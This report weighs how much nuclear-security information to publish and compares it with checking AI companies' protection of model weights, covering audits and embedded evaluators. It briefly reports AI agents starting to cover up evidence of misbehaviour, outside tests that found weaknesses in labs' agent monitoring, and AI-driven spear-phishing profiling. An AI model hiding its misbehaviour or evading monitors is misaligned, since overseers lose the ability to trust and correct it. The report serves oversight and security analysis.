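| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |
| Potentially useful, but not essential | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |

For one offshore oil platform, a diving magazine and a television drama episode gave details that the federal website did not.

The four datasets in the last row were two pipeline databases, a technical website about dams, and the NRC's Plant Information Books, which described the internal workings of nuclear facilities. Agencies had withdrawn all four or put them behind passwords since September 2001. RAND therefore had to rate the pipeline databases and the NRC's books from descriptions. Its rating gives only a little support to the NRC's decision to withdraw the books, because the analysts had not read them.

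The agencies had also restricted 35 other datasets in the sample, about nine in ten of all those restricted, and RAND did not find any of the 35 both useful and hard to replace. RAND accepted that caution may have been sensible just after the attacks but thought the agencies should review the restrictions.

The title of RAND's 2004 press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, is more confident than the study justifies. The analysts wrote that they could not rule out a special benefit to attackers. Their ratings were expert judgements that they did not test, for example by asking one team to plan an attack with the federal data and another to plan it without. The percentages also count every dataset equally, although one detailed description of a reactor could matter more than hundreds of road maps.

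For the NRC, the study's most important omission is the mosaic argument. RAND's assignment and schedule did not allow it to study what someone could learn by combining several sources, so its results neither support nor refute that argument. About 40 per cent of the 70 datasets that RAND considered at all significant were tools for comparing or analysing sites, which hints that combination matters. RAND thought people could reproduce most of these tools with simple analysis of other sources. It also advised officials worried about a combination to identify how an attacker might use the particular pieces, which is a stricter test than the NRC's task force adopted in 2005.

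### The guidelines that followed

In June 2005 the committee that coordinates federal mapping drew on RAND's work in the Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005). An organisation that produces data should ask three questions before restricting it:

1. Would the data help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
2. Is the sensitive information hard to observe and unavailable from other open sources?
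3. Do the security costs of publishing it outweigh the benefits to society?

Restriction is justified only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Even then, the organisation should first consider removing or blurring the sensitive part and publishing the rest. The committee did not consider a facility's existence or general layout sensitive. Its examples of details that might be sensitive included where a reactor site stores used fuel and which areas guards patrol.

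These guidelines are more demanding than the usefulness standard that the NRC adopted in May 2004, which resembles only the first of the three questions. The committee also warned that security advisers may overestimate the risk and are unlikely to know how much similar information is already public, which is a good reason to also consult the people who use the data.

The guidelines only partly address combined data. They recommend that an organisation that merges several datasets assess the result again and ask the owners of any sensitive sources whether the merged data is sensitive too. That works for an agency preparing a new map, but it can't prevent an attacker from combining public sources in private.

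### The claim that 80 per cent is public

Officials have often supported restrictions with a figure from an al-Qaeda training manual. In January 2003 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told the armed services to remove from their websites information that could benefit an adversary. His memo, quoted in The Register's *Rumsfeld orders .mil Web lockdown* (2003), cited a manual "recovered in Afghanistan". According to the manual, someone using public sources openly and legally could gather "at least 80%" of information about the enemy. Rumsfeld inferred that America's enemies regularly read Defense Department websites.

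The quotation is genuine, but the best-known copy of the manual came from England. Investigators found it in May 2000 in the Manchester home of a fugitive al-Qaeda suspect, according to Post's annotated translation, *Military Studies in the Jihad Against the Tyrants* (2004). American prosecutors used it the following year at the trial over the bombing of two US embassies in Africa. Rumsfeld may have had another copy in mind. According to a Justice Department note in the Federation of American Scientists' *Al Qaeda Training Manual*, the department released only selected passages because it did not want to help train terrorists.

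The manual's 80 per cent figure refers to what a reader can learn from newspapers, magazines, books, official publications and broadcasts. The manual does not explain how the figure was calculated, but says that it varies with a country's press freedom. It then quotes Allen Dulles, a former CIA director, on how much the Soviet Union learned from American newspapers. Dulles had told the Senate in 1947 that 80 per cent of intelligence comes from open sources, including diplomats and military attachés, and the manual's figure may come from him.

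The manual's next lesson, which is more relevant to nuclear plants, lists information that requires covert methods to collect, including information about "strategic buildings, important establishments, and military bases". A guarded nuclear plant would presumably belong on that list. The manual is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could learn most of what matters about a plant's defences from public documents.

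Other estimates of this kind vary too much to support any particular number. *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets* (Mercado 2005) cited surveys that put the share of the US government's intelligence coming from open sources between 35 and 95 per cent. The share is also a poor measure of how valuable each fact is. An attacker could know 80 per cent of the facts about a plant and still lack the few that determine whether an attack succeeds.

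People nevertheless continued to exaggerate the claim. In a staff newsletter at the National Security Agency, published in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, a writer quoted the figure and concluded that adversaries "can know exactly what we plan to do" without stealing a document. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, criticised Rumsfeld's order. He told The Register that almost any information could be useful to an adversary in some context, so the order could empty the military's websites. Aftergood did accept some withholding. His own organisation had taken down floor plans of an underground military site after September 2001, and he did not regret it.

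There is better evidence that al-Qaeda took research seriously. Ilardi (2008), in *Al Qaeda's Operational Intelligence*, quotes a description of the "scientific pre-examination of targets" to find the right one and the best way to attack it. This supports protecting information that attackers need for planning, but does not show that al-Qaeda got it from government websites.

### What plotters against the power grid used

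Court cases can show what particular plotters read. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Brandon Russell and Sarah Clendaniel planned to attack electricity substations around Baltimore to further Russell's violent extremist beliefs. According to the Justice Department, Clendaniel sent an informant five links to a public online map, each showing a substation. When Russell received a 20-year sentence, the department reported that evidence at his trial showed he had also posted links to open-source maps of infrastructure.

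Published information clearly helped these two people identify targets and tell others about them, but it is much less clear that withholding government maps would have stopped them. Substations are large, outdoors and often visible from a road, and the plotters were using a map that anyone could open. By RAND's tests, the locations were useful but also available elsewhere. The plotters' conversations with an informant exposed them, and a lack of information apparently did not hold them back.

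Russell's remarks to the informant support a more cautious view. He said that this kind of attack "has been studied" and discussed how damage might spread through the grid. Research that shows which parts of a network matter most could help an attacker more than a map, because nobody can see a part's importance from a road. RAND made an exception for this kind of information. However, the Justice Department's account does not identify any study, and Russell may have been exaggerating what he knew.

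Two successful attacks on the power grid provide less evidence about whether attackers use public sources. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, owned by PG&E, which also owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. A Homeland Security official said in 2015 that there were signs that an insider was involved. If so, removing public documents would have made little difference. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. Both cases went unsolved for years, so there was no trial at which prosecutors could show what the attackers had read.

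These cases also leave out people who gave up on attacking a site because they could not find enough information. Withholding information is supposed to have this effect, but such people might never attract the attention of the police. Most substations, unlike nuclear plants, also have no armed guards. A person may need little more than a location to damage an unguarded substation, whereas a group attacking a nuclear plant would also need to know how to get past its defences.

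### Evidence from software

Software provides much more data, because researchers regularly publish flaws and attackers exploit some of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made companies fix flaws sooner. At any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public. This is good evidence that openness can speed up repairs, which is its main security benefit in Swire's model.

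Disclosure can also help attackers. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks jumped when a company released a fix for a previously secret flaw, and then gradually declined. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and some users are slow to install it.

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that the number of flaws published that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. This suggests that most published flaws are of little use to attackers, or that attackers have more than they can use. But because the total doubled, a steady share still means that the number of exploited flaws doubled too, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

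The comparison with nuclear plants is weak because software is much easier to change than a plant's walls, and hackers can try far more often than armed attackers. Software users can also protect themselves by installing a fix, while people who live near a plant can only press the licensee or the NRC to act. The finding about faster repairs probably applies to nuclear plants better than the findings about attacks do, because licensees and software companies both dislike bad publicity.

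### AI and the mosaic argument

RAND's analysts spent several person-months finding and examining federal sources by hand. AI systems that search the web can now do much of this work faster, which makes it easier to combine scattered facts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which an AI tool searched for public information about each of 101 volunteers and produced accurate and useful profiles in 88 per cent of cases. AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

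That experiment was about people, who leave many traces online, and not about guarded buildings. It is still relevant to a plant because an attacker might look for employees to deceive or recruit. It also makes the mosaic argument somewhat more plausible than it was in 2005, when combining sources took more time and skill.

Faster searching also weakens the case for some removals, because taking down the NRC's copy of a document achieves less if an AI tool can quickly find another. Such a tool cannot find a fact that nobody has published, or infer it from unrelated facts. Officials who rely on the mosaic argument could now test it by giving an AI tool the public record and checking whether it can work out the protected fact. The result would be better evidence than a general claim that the pieces might be useful to someone.

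### What the absence of attacks can show

No armed group is known to have assaulted an American nuclear plant in the 25 years after September 2001, but attacks are so rare that this record cannot show whether secrecy helped prevent them. If the chance of an attack somewhere in the country were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in 25 years. If secrecy halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise only to 88 per cent, so 25 years without an attack would be likely in either case.

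Decisions about what to withhold have to rest on indirect evidence, which is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. RAND's finding that planning details are scarce supports keeping guard positions and detailed internal layouts secret. Little evidence supports hiding a plant's location, its general layout or anything visible from a public road.

The results of mock attacks are harder to judge. A recent failure could help someone choose a target, and only the NRC and the licensee would know about it, so it might well meet RAND's tests of usefulness and uniqueness. The decision to publish it would then depend on how much the public benefits from knowing. RAND found no comprehensive, accepted studies of the value of public access to geospatial information, and the benefit of knowing how a local plant's guards performed is probably no easier to measure.

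## Verifying AI developers' security without publishing it

Companies that develop advanced AI also rely on security measures that the public cannot inspect. Stolen AI models or methods could help criminals or hostile governments, but publishing a full description of a company's defences would make theft easier. Outsiders are therefore in much the same position as a nuclear plant's neighbours. Some of the remedies tried for plants already exist for AI companies, though mostly by voluntary agreement.

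### What AI developers protect, and from whom

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Someone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot disable the copy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside checks on the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. They warn that a theft of weights could make the safeguards on a company's public product irrelevant.

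Developers also guard their training methods, which could save a rival a lot of time and money. They protect the internal systems they use to build and monitor models too, where an intruder might tamper with a model instead of stealing it. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and they think there are probably many cases the public does not know about. They add that a company may defend its public product well but leave its stored weights comparatively exposed, so an audit of the product alone could be badly misleading.

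The attackers may be criminals, rival companies, dishonest employees or foreign intelligence services. A company's own AI agents, which carry out tasks on its computers with little supervision, are a newer concern. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, warned that agents were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that companies should treat the tools for recording agents' actions as critical to security.

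RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out the best-known scale for this kind of security. It sorts attackers into five classes and defines, for each class, a security level at which a company could probably stop them.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
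| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The NRC leaves figures like these out of its published design basis threat. RAND could publish them because they describe a general scale, and an attacker learns little from the scale until a company announces which level it has reached.

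The figures date from May 2024 and describe teams of human hackers. AI agents can now do some of that work, so $10,000 presumably buys a more capable attack than it did then. Google DeepMind used the levels in its safety framework in 2025. The European Union considered requiring level 3 in a draft code for AI companies but dropped the requirement, and the final code lets each company define its own security goal.

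### What companies publish and what the law requires

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which explains what dangers the company watches for and what protections it will add as its models improve. They also publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Both usually contain more about how models behave than about how hard they would be to steal.

Anthropic gave more detail than usual about its security in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. A company can safely describe this defence because the limit still works if the thief knows about it, and the exact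 speed can stay secret.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

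Under that rule, readers learn roughly what is missing and why, which is more than they learn from the NRC's page markings. But the company decides what to redact, and nobody outside it routinely compares the redacted version with the original.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes duties similar to those in California's law and also allows redactions, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California gives them 15 days in most cases.

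The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full framework, but the public gets at most a summary, with sensitive security and commercial details removed.

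When Brundage and colleagues compared these laws and the companies' own policies, information security was the only one of four types of risk that all of them covered fully. This coverage does not mean that anyone outside a company has checked its security, and the paper's main argument is that someone outside should.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot solve the problem alone, because many relevant details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose giving private auditors access to non-public information, and using four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

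| Level | Typical length | What the auditors see | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a little internal information about it | Some errors, with heavy reliance on the company's word |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Internal safety and security documents, samples of training logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | More about the company as a whole, but probably not deliberate deception |
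| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of models, and anything else that concerns the auditors | Subtler errors and some deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | That the company is not seriously deceiving them |

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A company that wanted to hide a security weakness could therefore probably do so under current audits, although an honest company could learn a lot from them.

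The levels are still more informative than the NRC's "reasonable assurance", a term that, according to the paper, safety-critical industries share. A reader who knows that an audit lasted six weeks and covered one system can judge how much weight to give it. The NRC's term applies equally to a plant that barely meets the standard and one that exceeds it.

To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, the paper suggests having an AI system analyse it and pass on a summary. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

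The auditors would normally work closely with the company, which could fix problems before the report came out. This is good for security, but the public may then read about a better-defended company than the auditors first found. Nuclear licensees got a similar benefit in the 1990s by adding guards before a mock attack. An AI audit could avoid the problem by reporting both the original result and the repair.

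### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began moving towards this kind of access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR would study the evidence and publish its conclusions.

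Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulation, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The company chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the pilot. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

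Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A few models, selected tests and their records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
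| What the company can have removed | Material in narrow preset categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| What the evaluator can disclose about removals | Whether they were justified | Whether they affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the ones most worth stealing. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so people other than the company's managers will see them.

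Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but thought it did not meet Altman's promise.

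These projects mostly don't cover security against theft. OpenAI's first four assessments cover alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards for models during training and internal use. None examines whether a spy could copy the weights. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a similar focus on models and their safeguards. METR's work at Anthropic may go further, because Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and its framework includes commitments on security.

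METR's earlier reviews suggest how it uses such access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence in the company's report inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the material its reviewers used from a previous review: five passages cut from the public version of that report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

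METR disagreed with the company again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is useful evidence that METR is willing to criticise its host in public.

Readers could not always check the reasons, though. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redaction categories that Anthropic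 announced in October are narrower, so later reports may contain more.

An evaluator with this much access also becomes a target. In February, METR (2026) explained that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but the NRC's worry that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak applies here too.

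### Nuclear practices and their AI counterparts

Nuclear security combines several practices that reveal part of the picture without revealing the whole defence. AI companies have versions of some of them:

| Nuclear practice | AI counterpart in late 2026 | What publication could reveal to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A public standard with secret details | Frameworks that name types of attacker, but no common minimum | Which attackers a company does not expect to stop |
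| Mock attacks on a fixed schedule | Tests that companies arrange when they choose | When staff are likely to be most alert |
| Yearly totals | No general count of security tests; California will publish totals of serious incidents | Very little, unless so few companies are included that readers can work out which one failed |
| Some details released after repair | Reports on some individual tests | A flaw that other companies may still have |
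| Vetted reviewers | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly studying model behaviour | Little from their reports, but they hold copies of secrets |
| Protected reporting | Legal protection for some employees | Nothing, if the report stays private |

The largest gap is the lack of a common minimum standard. Every reactor must meet the NRC's secret minimum, but under the Californian law and the EU code, an AI company largely chooses which attackers to defend against. It can therefore keep its promise and still be easy for a foreign intelligence service to steal from. A regulator could fix this by requiring RAND's level 3, for example, and publishing the requirement. This would tell spies that companies might not be able to stop them, but they could probably learn that by attempting a theft.

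California's totals will also leave out most thefts of model weights. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymous yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The NRC's yearly totals include minor lapses that hurt nobody. A count of security tests and successful break-ins across all frontier companies would be more useful, but because there are so few companies, it would be harder to keep anonymous than a count covering dozens of nuclear plants.

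AI evaluators explain what they have left out better than the NRC does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This reveals nothing to an attacker. The NRC could add a similar statement to its yearly report, saying whether the unpublished enclosure would change a reader's view of the totals.

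The law protects workers who report problems in both the nuclear and AI industries, but the protection is much narrower in AI. SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage serious risks and report a danger to the authorities, and it requires developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. A technician who notices an unlocked server room may not be covered.

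Scher (2026) suggests stronger incentives in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He was studying how governments could enforce an international halt to some AI research, but several of his 28 methods could also help verify security. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is to have an AI system read a company's code and report only breaches of the rules, so that human inspectors never see the rest. That would protect trade secrets well, but somebody would have to check that the company had shown the system all its code and that nobody had tampered with it.

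### A public statement about a security test

According to its list of publications, METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had run a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring.

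Even these short summaries tell readers who did the test, how long it took and that it found real weaknesses, with almost no help to an attacker. A company could give more detail about a test of its defences against theft. The following statement is invented:

> In March, four outside testers spent six weeks trying to copy the weights of our largest model. They began with an ordinary employee's account, and only two of our managers knew about the test. They tried five routes, and one worked. We closed that route, and the testers failed when they tried it again in May. We are not publishing details of the routes. The testers have approved this statement and agree that the omitted details would not change its meaning.

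The ordinary account shows that the company tested itself against a dishonest employee as well as an outsider. Only two managers knew about the test, so it came close to a surprise attack. The retest shows that the repair worked against the same attack, but it doesn't show that the testers would have failed if they had tried a sixth route.

One success in five attempts gives only a rough estimate of how often thieves would succeed. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of success would run from about 1 to 72 per cent. The result is more useful as proof that a serious weakness existed. If the company published results every year, readers could also see whether testers were finding it harder to get in.

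An attacker would learn that an employee's account had recently been enough to steal the weights. That might encourage someone to bribe an employee, which is a reason to publish only after the retest. The attacker would still not know which of the company's many systems had failed. Disclosure at that point fairly clearly helps defenders more than attackers, because the public learns about a serious failure that the company has already fixed.

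A vaguer statement, such as "Independent experts tested our security, and we have addressed their findings," could be true whether the testers succeeded five times or failed at the first step. Publishing it would be slightly safer, but the extra secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation.

### Where the comparison is weaker

The NRC can enter a plant, order changes, fine the owner and withdraw the licence. AI evaluators lack these legal powers, and METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The NRC has also stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, which Scher cites as a precedent for putting auditors inside AI companies.

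Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to object. The risk of revocation is the strongest of the three objections, and those disagreements do not resolve it. An evaluator that could lose its access has a reason to be selective about which objections it raises, even if nobody ever threatens it.

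Governments could legally require AI companies to accept outside evaluation instead of relying on their consent. The EU already has some power to demand documents and evaluate models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a US discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft had one Republican backer in early December. Government evaluators would be harder for companies to remove than evaluators admitted by consent, but they would still need technical skill and the freedom to publish.

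AI systems also change much faster than nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings could become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Testing software every three years, as is done at nuclear plants, would be close to useless. But a company can often repair software in days, so it has less excuse to keep a finding secret for years.

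State attackers are a bigger concern for AI developers than for nuclear plants. The NRC does not require plants to defend themselves against enemies of the United States, but a foreign intelligence service is one of the most likely thieves of a model's weights. Such a service has the patience to combine small disclosures and the money to recruit an insider, which makes the mosaic argument more plausible. It can also probe a company's network repeatedly, which weakens the case for keeping digital defences secret.

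Commercial secrecy is the hardest difference to deal with. A rival power company would gain little from a nuclear plant's guard schedule, but an AI developer's training methods are very valuable to its competitors. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were intended to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason to withhold evidence, and it could even slow a dangerous race. But when a company cites both competition and theft as reasons for redacting, readers can't easily tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or only a competitor. Evaluators could report the two kinds of redaction separately without revealing what either contained.
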